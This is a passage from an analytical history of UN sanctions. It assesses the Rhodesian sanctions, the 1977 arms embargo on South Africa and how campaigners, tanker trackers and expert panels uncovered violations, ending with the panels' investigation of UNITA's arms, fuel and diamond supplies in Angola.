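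The economists Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott estimated the total cost of the sanctions to Rhodesia at $130 million a year. That would have been about 9% of national income in 1971, a heavy burden for any economy, although Mlambo lists the estimate among the arguments that the burden was marginal.

The costs also grew over time. Machinery wore out, spare parts were scarce, and the country lacked the foreign currency to buy replacements. After 1975 the terms of trade worsened by a further 30%. Oil prices had risen for everyone, but Rhodesia also paid the middlemen's mark-ups. Eddie Cross, chief economist of Rhodesia's Agricultural Marketing Authority, later estimated that income per head in 1979 would have been 42% higher without sanctions. His estimate depends on his assumptions about how Rhodesia would have fared if it had declared independence and met no resistance abroad.

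### Effect on conduct

Sanctions were meant to bring down the rebel government or make it accept majority rule. In 1967 the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung argued that people hurt by sanctions might instead blame the foreigners who imposed them and rally behind their government. In theory, lost trade causes a recession, and discontented voters then push their leaders to give way. Rhodesia looked like an ideal candidate for this kind of pressure because it depended so heavily on one crop and a few customers.

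Two book-length studies, by Harry Strack (1978) and Donald Losman (1979), judged the sanctions a failure. Strack thought they had made white Rhodesians more united and more defiant. The record up to 1975 fits this view well. Exports fell most in 1966, when economic pressure should have done most to change the government's mind, but the government did not give in. In 1975, more whites were still arriving than leaving. But neither author was well placed to explain the end of the rebellion, because Strack published before the settlement and Losman published in the same year as the settlement.

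Hoogvelt and Child predicted in 1972 that a leaky embargo would force Rhodesia to industrialise, draw black workers into the economy and raise their expectations until they revolted. A revolt did come, but not in the way they described, since the guerrillas built their support among peasants.

Mozambique became independent on 25 June 1975, and in 1976 its new government closed the border to Rhodesian trade. Independence also opened Rhodesia's long eastern frontier to guerrillas, who by the end of 1976 had reached the south, west and centre of the country. Output fell that year and again in 1977. Net white migration turned from a gain of 1,925 people in 1975 to a loss of 7,072 in 1976 and 13,709 in 1978. The rally that Galtung described had ended, but the embargo had tightened and the war had spread at almost the same time, so the timing alone can't show which ended it.

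William Minter and Elizabeth Schmidt argued in *When Sanctions Worked* (1988) that sanctions and the guerrilla war reinforced each other. In their view, Rhodesia's economic boom had depended on replacing imports with local goods, and that strategy had reached its limits by the mid-1970s. Sanctions then made it harder for the government to pay for the war and undermined white confidence. They also increased black unemployment and poverty, which brought the guerrillas more support.

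The budget figures are consistent with this. Defence-related spending rose from 25% of the budget in 1975 to 40% in 1978, when white men aged 18 to 38 could expect up to half the year on duty. Rhodesia had to buy many of its weapons abroad, and one observer thought its forces were desperately short of helicopters despite the French supply. But the war would have taken money and workers out of the economy even under free trade, and the oil shock would have hurt it too. The evidence therefore supports the claim that sanctions made the war harder to afford, but not that they would have changed the government's policy without the war.

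South Africa had kept Rhodesia supplied for a decade, but in the later 1970s it cut back that support to push Smith into talks. Mlambo thinks the cutback finally decided the outcome. The pressure was economic, and it worked because South Africa could close Rhodesia's supply routes. But South Africa was acting for its own reasons, and the UN had not persuaded it to comply with sanctions.

In his memoirs, which defend his own record, Smith wrote that he accepted negotiations because the guerrillas were gaining support among the population and the Western powers would not recognise Rhodesia's independence. He did not mention trade losses, but the second reason is partly about sanctions, since recognition would presumably have ended them. In August 1979 the Commonwealth governments, meeting in Lusaka, also presented the end of sanctions as one result of a settlement. The warring parties reached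 that settlement later in the year at Lancaster House in London.

In his 2005 article, Mlambo concludes that sanctions were a significant factor, alongside the war and diplomatic pressure, but neither the only nor the most important one, and he accepts that nobody can measure their share. This fits the timing better than a verdict of outright success or failure. His argument that sanctions succeeded because majority rule eventually came is weaker, since the outcome would have been the same if the guerrillas alone had brought it about. In the later *Honoured More in the Breach than in the Observance*, he is more sceptical, calling the sanctions largely a sham and blaming the economic troubles after 1974 mainly on the war.

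### What the committee added

Few results can be traced to the committee's own cases. By the end of 1975 they included the convictions in three numbered cases and the copper cargo that Japan sent back. By then Rhodesia was exporting about $600 million of goods a year.

In 1973 the committee learned that an African airline was apparently flying an American-built DC-8 to and from Rhodesia. After the committee asked the US delegate for an explanation, the Commerce Department investigated and barred the airline from receiving any American exports, because it had misled officials about how it would use the aircraft and had not answered the allegations. Staats does not name the airline, but it was probably Affretair, which, according to Mlambo, was registered in Gabon and flew Rhodesian beef abroad as Gabonese, although Gabon produced no beef. The penalty did not end the trade. Gabon later told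 the committee that Affretair no longer existed because the national airline had absorbed it, but in October 1977 the committee heard that the same staff were running two successor companies.

The committee may have had more effect when it exposed a gap in the rules. It had debated a hotel chain and two car rental companies whose American brand names were used in Rhodesia through South African franchises. The Treasury considered this legal. In April 1976 the Security Council banned such agreements in resolution 388, and the Treasury then told the American companies to end them. Two had done so by the end of May, and the third said it had cancelled its agreement in 1974. This took weeks, whereas the committee's cargo cases often took years, but the companies were well known and subject to American law.

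The committee did not uncover the two most serious violations itself. The first was a plan by Austrian, West German and Swiss firms to finance an expansion of Rhodesia's steelworks from 400,000 to one million tons a year. The *Sunday Times* revealed it in April 1974, using documents from McIntosh, a jailed informant who had worked for a Rhodesian merchant bank. The committee called it the most serious case it had handled and published a special report in January 1975. Mlambo's account mentions no prosecution of the companies.

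The second was the oil trade, which church activists, a journalist and finally a British inquiry exposed. Only two of the committee's cases in 1975 concerned fuel, and Britain, its main informant, had good reason not to point the committee to Shell and BP.

Other results are impossible to attribute. None of these sources gives the number of Britain's 34 prosecutions that began with a committee case. Probably few did, because information usually flowed from Britain to the committee. Staats does not say how many of the American investigations began with the committee either. In 1974 American airlines cancelled their agreements with Air Rhodesia at the request of US regulators, soon after activists had raised the matter with the committee, but the regulators may have been responding to the press.

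No one can count the deals that companies avoided because they feared exposure. Kakutani (2017), in *MNC Decision Making under Sanctions*, treats the decision to break an embargo as a choice between extra profit and the risk of punishment. That risk deters a company only if it expects someone to notice. The committee must have increased the risk somewhat by publishing the names of ships and companies. Any such effect would be part of the discount on Rhodesian exports, along with middlemen's profits and the fear of national customs officers. The surviving price data are too crude to separate them.

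## The arms embargo against South Africa and those who monitored it

On 4 November 1977, after South Africa had spent a decade helping Rhodesia evade sanctions, the Security Council imposed an embargo on South Africa itself. This embargo was much narrower than the Rhodesian sanctions, covering only the supply of arms. The new committee handled only a few suspected violations, whereas the Rhodesia committee had built up hundreds of case files. Campaigners, journalists and researchers did much of the monitoring.

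### From a request to an order

The UN Security Council first asked states to stop selling arms to South Africa in August 1963. The reasoning, as Gervasi (1977) explained to a US House subcommittee, was that South Africa could not make advanced weapons economically, so without foreign suppliers its government would find it harder to resist demands at home for an end to apartheid. But the embargo was still voluntary, and France, among others, kept selling. By 1977 South Africa had large stocks of weapons and its own arms industry, as Ghana's ambassador complained at the Council's *2398th Meeting* (1982).

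In resolution 418 the UN Security Council ordered all states to stop providing South Africa with "arms and related matériel", including ammunition, military vehicles, paramilitary police equipment and spare parts. States also had to stop supplying equipment, or granting new licences, for making and maintaining these goods there. The Council only called on states to review licences that companies had already granted, "with a view to terminating them". It also told states not to help South Africa make nuclear weapons.

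On 9 December, in resolution 421, the UN Security Council (1977) set up a committee of all its members. The committee was to examine the Secretary-General's report on how states were applying the embargo, study ways to make the embargo more effective and ask states for more information about what they had done. It would report to the Council with recommendations. Unlike the Rhodesia committee's mandate, this one did not mention violations.

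The first replies from governments revealed little about compliance. Most of the 118 governments that answered the Secretary-General simply promised to obey, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee Established by Resolution 421 (1977)* (1980). A few passed laws. Denmark made violations punishable by up to three years in prison. Sweden's decree also covered brokers and applied to Swedish citizens abroad, closing the gap that Switzerland and others had left open in the Rhodesian case. The Netherlands relied on its general policy for arms exports.

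### What the embargo left open

Resolution 418 did not mention dual-use goods, and governments differed on which of them the embargo covered. Abdul Minty, who directed the World Campaign against Military and Nuclear Collaboration with South Africa, was the committee's most persistent witness. He told the committee that a British company, ICL, had supplied computers for the South African police and for a weapons plant. The British government answered that the embargo did not cover the computers because they were not part of a weapons system. West Germany approved the sale of a radar and communications system called Advokaat as civilian equipment. South Africa used it at a site that its defence white paper described as a joint maritime operations centre.

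The United States was stricter at first. It banned all exports to the South African army and police, and civilians who bought American light aircraft had to certify that neither would use them. The US embassy in Pretoria then made end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that buyers have kept such promises. Minty doubted that the aircraft buyers had kept theirs, because South Africa's air commando squadrons flew privately owned planes. In March 1982 the Reagan administration again allowed American companies to sell non-military goods to the army and police. Crockett (1982), a Democratic congressman, said this undermined the spirit of the UN embargo even if it complied with the letter.

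Spare parts were harder to control than the wording of resolution 418 suggests, because some civilian and military machines use the same parts. The Lockheed L-100 is the civilian version of the C-130 Hercules, a military transport. Safair, an airline partly owned by the South African government, flew L-100s, and the United States went on supplying parts for them. American officials reviewed Safair's log of parts and compared it with the rate at which parts wore out in their own large C-130 fleet. They concluded that Safair received too few parts to keep the South African air force's C-130s flying as well. But those aircraft were still flying, so the United States suggested that the committee find out who was supplying their parts.

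Minty considered existing manufacturing licences the main loophole for South Africa's own arms production. In 1964 the Italian company Aermacchi had licensed South Africa's Atlas Aircraft to build a jet known locally as the Impala, and by Minty's count Atlas had built more than 200. Italy told the committee that Aermacchi had granted the licence once and for all, with no clause for ending it. It also argued that Atlas no longer needed Italian parts or advice, so withdrawing the licence would not stop production and might even save South Africa money. This argument was convenient for Italy but probably correct.

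Resolution 418 also did not stop foreign companies from investing in South African arms production, and the committee found that local subsidiaries of foreign corporations were making military goods. The resolution banned equipment for making arms, but the United States said its arms export law covered factory machinery only if the machinery itself was on the US list of military goods.

The last gap was that the committee had no investigators and studied only the violations that others reported to it, and states rarely reported any. When published reports alleged that a Spanish ship, the *Allul*, had carried 2,830 Belgian rifles towards South Africa, three governments replied. Spain said that British authorities had detained the ship at Rochester with rifles aboard and papers that falsely named the Spanish army as the customer, and that the ship had unloaded the rifles in Belgium in August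 1978. Britain and Belgium described a voyage in December 1978 and said that the ship's manifest listed no arms. These accounts may concern two different voyages, but the committee could only print them one after another.

### Sixteen remedies and what became of them

In June 1980 the Council told the committee to propose ways of closing the loopholes, and in September the committee produced 16 recommendations. Britain placed a general reservation on all of them, France objected to eight, and the United States objected to five. The Council then took two years to debate the report, and by that time the committee had not met "for a long time", according to the chairman of the General Assembly's Special Committee against Apartheid.

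The Council took up one of the remedies in 1984, when resolution 558 asked states not to import South African arms. It returned to the rest in resolution 591 of November 1986. The table below compares the 1980 list with the two resolutions, using the text of resolution 591, which recalls resolution 558 (UN Security Council, 1986).

| Remedy proposed in 1980 | Objection besides Britain's | Outcome by 1986 |
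|---|---|---|
| Stop embargoed goods arriving through third countries | None | Taken up for components |
| Ban spare parts and servicing | None | Taken up, but only for "official" servicing |
| End existing manufacturing licences | France | Dropped |
| Ban transfers of arms-making technology | None | Dropped |
| Ban investment in arms production | France, US | Dropped |
| Ban dual-use goods | France, US | Narrowed |
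| Define arms to cover everything meant for the army and police | France | Narrowed |
| End all nuclear collaboration | France, US | Narrowed to help with weapons |
| Set stiff penalties in national law | None | Taken up, without "stiff" |
| Ban recruitment for South Africa's forces | US | Dropped |
| End military exchanges and visits | France | Taken up in general terms |
| Ban imports of South African arms | None | Taken up in 1984 and repeated |
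| Refuse orders placed through NATO's coding system for supplies | France | Dropped |
| Study arms flows and investigate violations | None | Left to governments |
| Create a sanctions branch in the UN Secretariat | France, US | Dropped |
| Make nuclear trade conditional on full inspection (one member's proposal) | None | Dropped |

France or the United States had objected to nine of these remedies. The Council dropped five of the nine and narrowed three. It took up, at least in part, four of the seven that neither country had objected to. This pattern is consistent with the two countries' veto power having influenced the Council, but it does not prove that their objections decided each case.

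The committee had wanted to ban any item that South Africa could convert to military use, such as aircraft, computers and four-wheel-drive vehicles. The new rule on dual-use goods, in Resolution 591, lists much the same items but applies only if a state has reason to believe that they are going to the army or police, have a military capacity and are meant for military purposes. A government could therefore approve a computer for the police payroll. In the same resolution, the Security Council asked states to avoid "any activities" in South Africa that might contribute to its military strength. Governments could have read that as a ban on arms investment, but nothing forced them to.

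Resolution 591 also used weaker language than resolution 418, urging, requesting and calling upon states to act, whereas the Council "decides" in 418 that they shall stop supplying arms. The committee still had no investigators, and the Council only asked it to continue its efforts.

### The Space Research Corporation

The largest known violation of the embargo grew out of the war in Angola. In 1975 South African troops invaded the country with encouragement from the CIA but were outmatched by Soviet-made artillery. That October they asked the CIA's station chief in Pretoria for 155 mm guns. A working group of the National Security Council refused because the sale might break American law. A House subcommittee later found that the CIA had kept looking for a way to meet the request, according to *Scope of CIA Involvement in Weapons Deal Unclear* (Hemingway, 1982).

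South Africa got what it wanted from the Space Research Corporation, a company on the Vermont-Quebec border. Its founder, Gerald Bull, was a leading designer of long-range artillery. The company obtained more than 65,000 unfinished shells from the US Army, which approved the order in four days without finding out where the shells were going. The State Department's arms export office sent a letter that the company could easily read as waiving the licence requirement. Sixteen people working for the company travelled to and from South Africa without customs officials noticing.

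Between 1976 and 1978 the company shipped about 60,000 shells, at least four guns and other equipment to South Africa. It moved American goods to Canada and then sent them abroad by indirect routes. Some went through Antigua. Another consignment, about 30,000 shells in 52 containers, went to Barcelona, where a Spanish company had chartered a Dutch ship, the *Breezand*. The ship reached Durban in July 1978. Dutch investigators later found that the cargo manifest and the charter agreement described the cargo differently, and cleared the Dutch shipping company of malicious intent. Spain found that governments had been too ready to accept end-use papers that had no international standing, and it proposed a standard certificate for all arms exporters.

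Outsiders exposed the deal. In 1978 Joshua Nkomo, a leader of the Zimbabwean liberation movement, named a South African-owned ship, the *Tugelaland*, that had carried munitions through Antigua. Journalists did much of the detailed work. Hemingway's newspaper, the *Burlington Free Press*, published a series on the case, and the Canadian broadcaster Eric Malling traced three separate shipments, according to The Gazette (1981). The committee learned of the case from published reports, then wrote to the governments concerned and printed their answers.

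The penalties were light. Bull and the company's president, Rodgers Gregory, pleaded guilty in the United States in March 1980. Each received a year in prison with six months suspended; one served four months and the other four and a half. The American court fined the company $45,000, but the company went bankrupt and never paid. In Canada its Quebec branch pleaded guilty to seven charges and was fined $55,000. Together, the two fines came to less than two dollars a shell. Spain took legal action against the Spanish company involved.

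Bull told The Gazette that he had thought the weapons were going to Spain and that a Belgian partner, PRB, had arranged the deal. He said he had pleaded guilty to end the legal costs. His plea also meant that no trial examined how much American officials had known. The House subcommittee concluded that the CIA had been at least seriously negligent, and that some of its staff might have deliberately evaded US policy. The United States, however, told the UN committee that the investigation and its outcome showed that resolution 418 was effective.

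That claim holds for state compliance in a limited sense, since two governments prosecuted a company that had broken the rules. It fails for the effect on supply, because South Africa already had the shells, guns and know-how by the time of the guilty pleas. It used Bull's work to build its own long-range guns, and in September 1982 its defence minister unveiled one on a self-propelled mount. After prison, Bull worked for Saddam Hussein's Iraq, and an assassin killed him in Brussels, as Vermont Public's *When the space race and arms dealing came to the Northeast Kingdom* (2022) recounts.

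American prosecutors won much larger fines in a later case, but only after the embargo had ended. From 1978 to 1989 a Pennsylvania company, International Signal and Control, smuggled munitions and technology to South Africa. In 1991 a grand jury charged ten Americans and Armscor, the South African state arms company. Some of the smuggled artillery fuses had gone on to Iraq, which used them against American troops in the Gulf War, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Americans Accused of Sending Arms to South Africa* (1991). The Wisconsin Project's *South African Firms Settle Arms Smuggling Case* reports that Armscor and two other South African companies settled in February 1997 for fines totalling $11.5 million.

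### Israel and other suppliers

Several speakers in the Council's 1982 debate accused Israel of supplying South Africa. The Special Committee's chairman said Israel had provided warships with missiles, and Jordan said it had done more than any other country to help South Africa develop weapons. These speakers were hostile to Israel and offered little documentation. But Israel's own letters to the committee are not entirely consistent. In February 1979 it wrote that it had called on its industry to end past licences for making and maintaining arms in South Africa, which implies that such licences existed, but in June 1980 it "firmly" rejected Minty's allegations.

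In 1987 the US State Department gave Congress better evidence, in a report Congress had required. The department wrote that Israel appeared to have sold South Africa military systems and given it technical help regularly until that March, when the Israeli government decided to sign no new military contracts. The United States was Israel's ally, and the department had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

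Other suppliers usually claimed that their goods were old, civilian or stolen. France said its contracts had lapsed in 1977 and it would not renew licences, which left South Africa with the Mirage fighters it had already bought or built. Italy said it had licensed no military aircraft or parts since 1972. In 1979 several Soviet-made tanks reached Durban from Libya, and the United States said they had gone on to Rhodesia. Libya said it had sent the tanks to Uganda and the shipping company had diverted them. A French inquiry found that the shipping company, which was French, had chartered the vessel to another firm, and held that firm responsible.

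### Monitors outside the Council

The embargo committee depended on outsiders for most of its information. The Special Committee's chairman told the Council that most of the embargo committee's monitoring had used information from his own committee or from people and groups it supported. Unlike the British officials behind most of the Rhodesia cases, the campaigners who watched South Africa had no intelligence service and relied on newspapers, trade journals and contacts in industry.

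Minty was honorary secretary of the British Anti-Apartheid Movement, from which his World Campaign had grown. The campaign had no access to South African bases or customs records, so he often started from weapons that South Africa visibly had. He asked, for example, where it was getting parts if its Mirages and helicopters were still flying three years after suppliers had supposedly cut off spares. He then named the likely suppliers and urged the committee to question them. This method could show that something was getting through, but not who had sent it. Aircraft can fly for years on old stocks or on parts taken from other aircraft. Italy also complained that some of his examples were from before 1972.

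His questions did make governments explain themselves in writing. In its replies to him, the United States described its end-use checks and its review of Safair's log. He also complained that West Germany allowed the company Varian MAT to export instruments that could be used in a uranium enrichment plant. In July 1980 West Germany told the committee that such instruments now needed an export licence, and that it would refuse one unless the buyer clearly had another use for them. The timing suggests that his complaint helped bring about this change, although West Germany did not say so.

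### The oil embargo and the tanker trackers

South Africa had coal but almost no crude oil. Arab producers stopped selling to it in 1973, and Iran, which had supplied about nine-tenths of its imports, stopped after the 1979 revolution. African governments wanted the Council to make the oil embargo mandatory, but it never agreed. Ghana's ambassador argued in 1982 that an arms embargo that left out oil was incomplete because an army cannot move without it. The oil embargo remained a collection of national policies and General Assembly appeals, and companies that violated it were often breaking no law in the countries where they were based.

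Producers had trouble enforcing their own bans because oil can be resold at sea. Jordan's ambassador complained that once a tanker had left port, the company that owned the cargo could sell it wherever it liked. In an extreme case, the tanker *Salem* left Kuwait in late 1979 with nearly 200,000 tons of crude meant for Europe and secretly unloaded most of it in Durban. The crew sank the ship off Senegal in January 1980 to hide the theft, and their rescuers noticed that they had packed their suitcases.

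Two Dutch anti-apartheid groups founded the Shipping Research Bureau in Amsterdam in 1980 to find oil deliveries to South Africa. The bureau started with commercial records of ship movements used by insurers and shipping companies, and looked for large tankers that had passed near South Africa and could have stopped there. It checked their voyages against information from ports, seamen and the press, and asked shipowners, oil companies and governments to comment before it published. Tanker crews tried to avoid detection by painting over the ship's name, keeping radio silence or declaring a false destination.

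An invented voyage shows how the records could expose a false destination. A tanker loads in the Persian Gulf on 1 March and declares that it is going to Rotterdam around the Cape of Good Hope. On 5 April it is back in the Gulf, empty. The voyage to Rotterdam is about 11,000 nautical miles, which takes 35 days at 13 knots, so the ship could have got there by 5 April but not returned. A round trip to Durban takes roughly 24 days, which would leave about ten for waiting and unloading. The tanker might instead have unloaded in Kenya or transferred its cargo to another ship, so the researchers still need a port or a crew member to confirm a delivery to Durban.

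The share of deliveries that such research identified is harder to establish, because South Africa made it a crime to publish information about its oil supplies. Researchers could add up the cargoes they had found but had to estimate total imports. If they found 7 million tons in a year and total imports were 14 million, they had identified half. If imports were 12 million tons, the share would be 58%, and if they were 16 million, 44%. The bureau did not claim to have found every delivery.

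In 1986 the General Assembly created an intergovernmental group of 11 states to monitor oil shipments to South Africa. The group sent allegations, many of them from the bureau, to the governments concerned and published them with any replies. It could embarrass a government or a shipowner, but it could not order either to stop. Its procedure resembled that of the Rhodesia committee, but oil shipments to South Africa were not under a mandatory embargo.

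### Effect on supply

Neither embargo cut South Africa off, but both made supplies more expensive. In 1986 President P. W. Botha said that the country had paid 22 billion rand more for oil between 1973 and 1984 than it normally would have, or about 1.8 billion rand a year. He did not publish his calculation, and it is unclear how he separated the cost of the embargo from the rise in world prices. South Africa also built two large plants in the early 1980s to make fuel from coal. In *Norms and sanctions*, Klotz (1996) calls the country's ability to get around the oil boycott the most notable case of evasion.

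The effect of the arms embargo varied with the type of weapon. South Africa could make artillery once it had Bull's designs, and by 1982 it was advertising its weapons worldwide. Jordan's ambassador said South Africa was possibly the tenth-largest arms exporter. The embargo had therefore encouraged an industry that could survive without foreign suppliers and earn money abroad. But much of this industry began under the voluntary embargo, when companies could still legally sell South Africa licences and machinery, so a mandatory embargo in 1963 would have faced a much weaker industry.

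Fighter aircraft were harder to replace. South Africa could not design a modern fighter or engine on its own, so it rebuilt its old Mirages in the 1980s with Israeli help. In the fighting in southern Angola in 1987 and 1988, its pilots met newer Soviet-built MiG-23s and lost their earlier control of the air. The embargo was only part of the reason, because better air defences and the distance from South African bases also worked against them.

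### Effect on conduct

The arms embargo was supposed to weaken a government that ruled by force, but it showed little sign of doing so in its first decade. South Africa repeatedly attacked its neighbours after 1977 and suppressed protest at home. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk released Nelson Mandela, and in 1991 parliament repealed the main apartheid laws. By then many countries had added trade and financial sanctions, mostly in the mid-1980s, so the effects of the arms and oil embargoes are hard to separate from those of the other sanctions.

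Klotz thinks sanctions played a substantial role, but that most researchers look for it in the wrong place. In her view, sanctions promoted a norm of racial equality and changed what South Africans wanted as well as what they could afford. Banks refused new loans and companies left, partly because of government sanctions and partly because they had come to see the country as a bad risk. She cites a 1989 survey in which white South Africans took sanctions seriously. In a March 1992 referendum, white voters chose by a large majority to continue de Klerk's reforms, and she argues that the prospect of renewed isolation, including from international sport, helped persuade them. Even if she is right, public admissions that sanctions worked would be rare, because supporting them had been illegal.

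The economist Philip Levy concludes that the economic sanctions of the mid-1980s probably played a very small role in South Africa's political change. They did limited economic damage, and the change came years later. He gives more weight to other developments, including the collapse of the communist bloc, which removed the threat the government had long used to justify its rule. He accepts that the sanctions cannot be ruled out as a cause, because they came before the change, and he thinks their main effect was psychological.

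Klotz and Levy reach different conclusions, but both doubt that trade losses alone ended apartheid. They differ over how much the psychological effect mattered. The referendum is good evidence that isolation mattered to white voters, but it came two years after Mandela's release, so it helps explain why the reforms survived more than why they began. Levy's timing argument is strongest against the arms embargo, which had been mandatory for more than 12 years when Mandela was released. It is weaker against foreign banks' refusal to renew loans in 1985, which put immediate pressure on the government and came less than five years before his release.

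## How independent panels investigate violations

The committee on South Africa had no investigators, so campaigners and journalists did much of its work. During the 1990s the Security Council imposed many more embargoes, mostly on countries at war, and its committees struggled to monitor them from New York. Diplomats there could write to governments for information, but the officials who knew most about a shipment had sometimes arranged it themselves. The diplomats could not visit airstrips or ask pilots where they had refuelled.

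### From Rwanda to Angola

In September 1995, the Security Council created the International Commission of Inquiry on Rwanda. The Council had banned arms sales to Rwanda in May 1994, during the genocide, but hardly anyone was enforcing the ban. Resolution 1013 told the commission to collect information, investigate reported violations and recommend ways to stop them. Kapoor treats it as the first modern panel of experts. She cites Alex Vines, a researcher and former panel member, who holds that the embargo went from virtually unenforced to closely watched. Vines was judging the monitoring, so his assessment doesn't show how many weapons the commission kept out.

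Independent panels went from an experiment to a model during the sanctions on UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement led by Jonas Savimbi that had gone back to war after losing the 1992 election. The Council banned sales of arms and fuel to UNITA in 1993, later added measures against its offices, travel and money, and banned its diamonds in June 1998, but UNITA went on buying what it needed. In January 1999 the Angola sanctions committee, chaired by the Canadian ambassador Robert Fowler, began a new effort to make the measures work. As part of it, Fowler visited Africa and Europe to raise awareness of the sanctions and tighten compliance. On 4 May he proposed two panels, each with six months to trace UNITA's arms, oil, diamonds and money, and the Council agreed three days later.

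The two panels merged into one, chaired by Anders Möllander of Sweden. Some of its ten members had served on the Rwanda commission. The panel visited nearly 30 countries, and in March 2000 it accused companies, brokers and sitting presidents by name. Fowler told the Council that this had made everyone nervous because "it's not done", according to the United Nations (2000) record of the debate. Panels for Sierra Leone, Liberia and Somalia soon followed.

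### How a panel works

The Council decides how many experts a panel has, what they investigate and for how long, usually a year at a time. A permanent member can veto the renewal, as Russia did with the North Korea panel in 2024.

The UN Secretariat then looks for candidates through a roster, advertisements and suggestions from governments and former experts. It typically advertises for people with at least ten years of professional experience, including three in the field. Council members sometimes lobby discreetly for their own nationals, and one of Kapoor's interviewees described the panels as "institutionalized cartels" in which informal referrals and automatic reappointments replaced open hiring.

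The Secretariat sends its proposed names to the sanctions committee under the no-objection procedure. If nobody objects, the Secretary-General appoints the experts in a letter to the Council's president. Any Council member can block a candidate without giving a reason, so nobody outside the committee can tell whether the member doubted the candidate's competence or feared what the candidate might find. Objections usually come from the permanent members, according to one of Kapoor's interviewees. A country that does not want to be seen closing a panel can instead leave it without an arms or finance specialist by blocking candidates.

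Experts work as consultants on short contracts, without paid leave or medical insurance. The UN intends this to keep them independent, since they have no career in the organisation to protect, but Kapoor reports complaints that these terms also deter good candidates. A UN convention protects experts from arrest on missions and their papers from seizure. Most work from home between trips.

The investigation usually starts with letters, which the panel's coordinator signs and the Secretariat sends to governments, companies and individuals. Narrow questions are the most useful. A government can answer a general question about compliance with a general assurance, but if it denies a specific sale, a document may later contradict it. The Angola panel, for example, asked four East European governments about any arms sales since 1997 that involved papers from Togo.

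Experts also travel to interview witnesses and inspect sites, but only where the host government allows it. Burkina Faso twice refused to let the Angola panel see an airport that the panel's sources said arms flights had used. In 2013 Rwanda denied visas to two experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Experts collect export permits, cargo papers, flight plans and company records, and compare them with witnesses' accounts.

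The panel then writes a draft, often after asking the people it accuses for a response. Secretariat staff comment on drafts, and the committee discusses the finished report. No committee or government can order a panel to change its text, but a specialist told Kapoor that pressure to weaken or strengthen particular claims was common. The report normally becomes public after the committee has considered it, but a Council member can delay publication. In April 2016 Russia was blocking a report that linked an alleged Sudanese war criminal to profits from gold, and the UN did not issue it until September.

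### What counts as proof

Panels use a lower standard of proof than the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal courts. It is nearer to "preponderance of evidence", which means that a claim is more likely true than false. No single rule binds them, but the UN's lawyers reportedly advise them to support each allegation with two independent, verifiable sources. Kapoor found it unclear whether panels always do so.

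Panels use a lower standard of proof than criminal courts partly because they cannot demand evidence. If they had to meet the criminal standard, they could rarely name anyone, because the suspect usually holds the decisive documents. Panels also cannot fine or jail the people they name, although being named can still drive away customers, and a panel's findings may lead the committee to freeze those people's assets.

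A second source adds much less if it is not independent of the first. Two defectors who heard the same rumour from the same commander, for example, are effectively one source. Suppose two witnesses each have a one in five chance of wrongly naming a country as the origin of a shipment. The chance that both are wrong is one in 25 if their errors are unrelated, but still one in five if the second witness is only repeating what the first told him.

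The Angola panel explained its strict rules of evidence in the United Nations' *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000). It used only information that more than one trusted source had confirmed. To name a political leader, it required direct evidence and support from at least two other credible sources. It accepted that these rules would leave some important sanctions-breakers unnamed.

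### The Angola investigation

The panel's best evidence came from captured material and defectors. In October 1999 the Angolan army captured Andulo, UNITA's main base, along with equipment and records of how the movement had supplied itself. Several UNITA officers defected. In January 2000 Fowler and two panel members flew to Angola and filmed interviews with them, including General Jacinto Bandua, who had been in charge of UNITA's strategic purchases since 1996.

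The interviewers met these witnesses at the former headquarters of the UN mission, with no Angolan officials in the room. They asked to see several of them at short notice, which left little time for coaching. But the military defectors had kept their ranks in the Angolan army and so had reason to please the government, which meant their testimony needed corroboration from people on the other side of the deals.

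They described a trade that depended on end-user certificates, in which the buying country's government declares that the weapons are for its own use. UNITA could not issue these, so it obtained them from friendly presidents and passed them to arms brokers, who used them to buy weapons in Eastern Europe. Until 1997 the certificates came from President Mobutu of Zaire, in exchange for diamonds and cash. After rebels overthrew him, President Eyadéma of Togo became the main supplier. UNITA's former representative in Togo said that Togo's share was normally 20% of the imported arms, which Eyadéma could take in weapons or money.

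The panel tested this account most thoroughly in Bulgaria's case. Bandua, whose job included checking deliveries against their paperwork, had often seen Bulgaria listed as the flights' origin. The officer who ran Andulo's control tower confirmed that flights had come from Bulgaria, and a captured colonel had described ammunition boxes with Bulgarian markings. The panel then wrote to the Bulgarian government, which answered that it had issued 19 permits for arms exports to Togo since the start of 1997. Ukraine said it had authorised none. Belarus and Russia had given no substantive reply when the panel finished its report.

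Bulgaria's answer fit the defectors' story, and the government had no reason to invent the permits, but the answer did not prove that its officials knew where the weapons were going. Bulgaria also supported the defectors' account of training. Bandua said UNITA men had gone abroad posing as Zairians, although they spoke Portuguese rather than French. Bulgaria confirmed that it had taught 40 "Zairian" specialists to use an anti-aircraft missile system in 1996.

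In April 2000 the Council created a five-member Monitoring Mechanism to follow up the panel's leads. According to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Monitoring Mechanism on Angola Sanctions* (2000), Bulgaria showed the Mechanism 18 certificates in Togo's name. Exporters had used nine of them, fully or in part, for weapons that included 20 anti-aircraft guns and 18 self-propelled guns. Some certificates mixed French and English, and several had the same date. A certificate was usually a letter on official paper with a seal, a coat of arms and a signature, so an official in Sofia who had never seen a real one from Togo would have had trouble recognising a fake.

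Fuel was UNITA's most obvious weakness. Bandua said it had acquired 2.3 million litres between 1996 and 1998, or about 115 tanker lorries' worth. By January 1999, after heavy fighting had resumed, it had less than five lorry-loads left, and Savimbi personally approved every withdrawal. Bandua said that President Compaoré of Burkina Faso then agreed to help send three planeloads of diesel, each carrying 20,000 litres, or enough to fill one lorry. The panel also received British information about fuel flights from Botswana, but too late to investigate.

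UNITA paid for the war with diamonds. It made up parcels worth $4 million to $5 million, and its valuers agreed on a price with the arms broker's valuers. It also met dealers from Antwerp in Burkina Faso's capital, where the president's office provided an escort. Antwerp handled nearly 80% of the world's rough diamonds, and thousands of traders there had not joined a voluntary register. Nobody could trace a stone once it was polished. Belgium had set up a task force on the problem in 1999, but it had never met. UNITA also kept most of its savings in rough diamonds, which protected them from any order to freeze bank accounts.

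### What changed in Angola

By December 2000 far fewer supplies were reaching UNITA than a year earlier. The Monitoring Mechanism heard of small amounts of fuel coming from Zambia, often carried on foot, and could not rule out that some ammunition and light weapons were also getting through. UNITA had lost important diamond areas, although it had built up large stocks of stones. Its network of representatives abroad was still operating.

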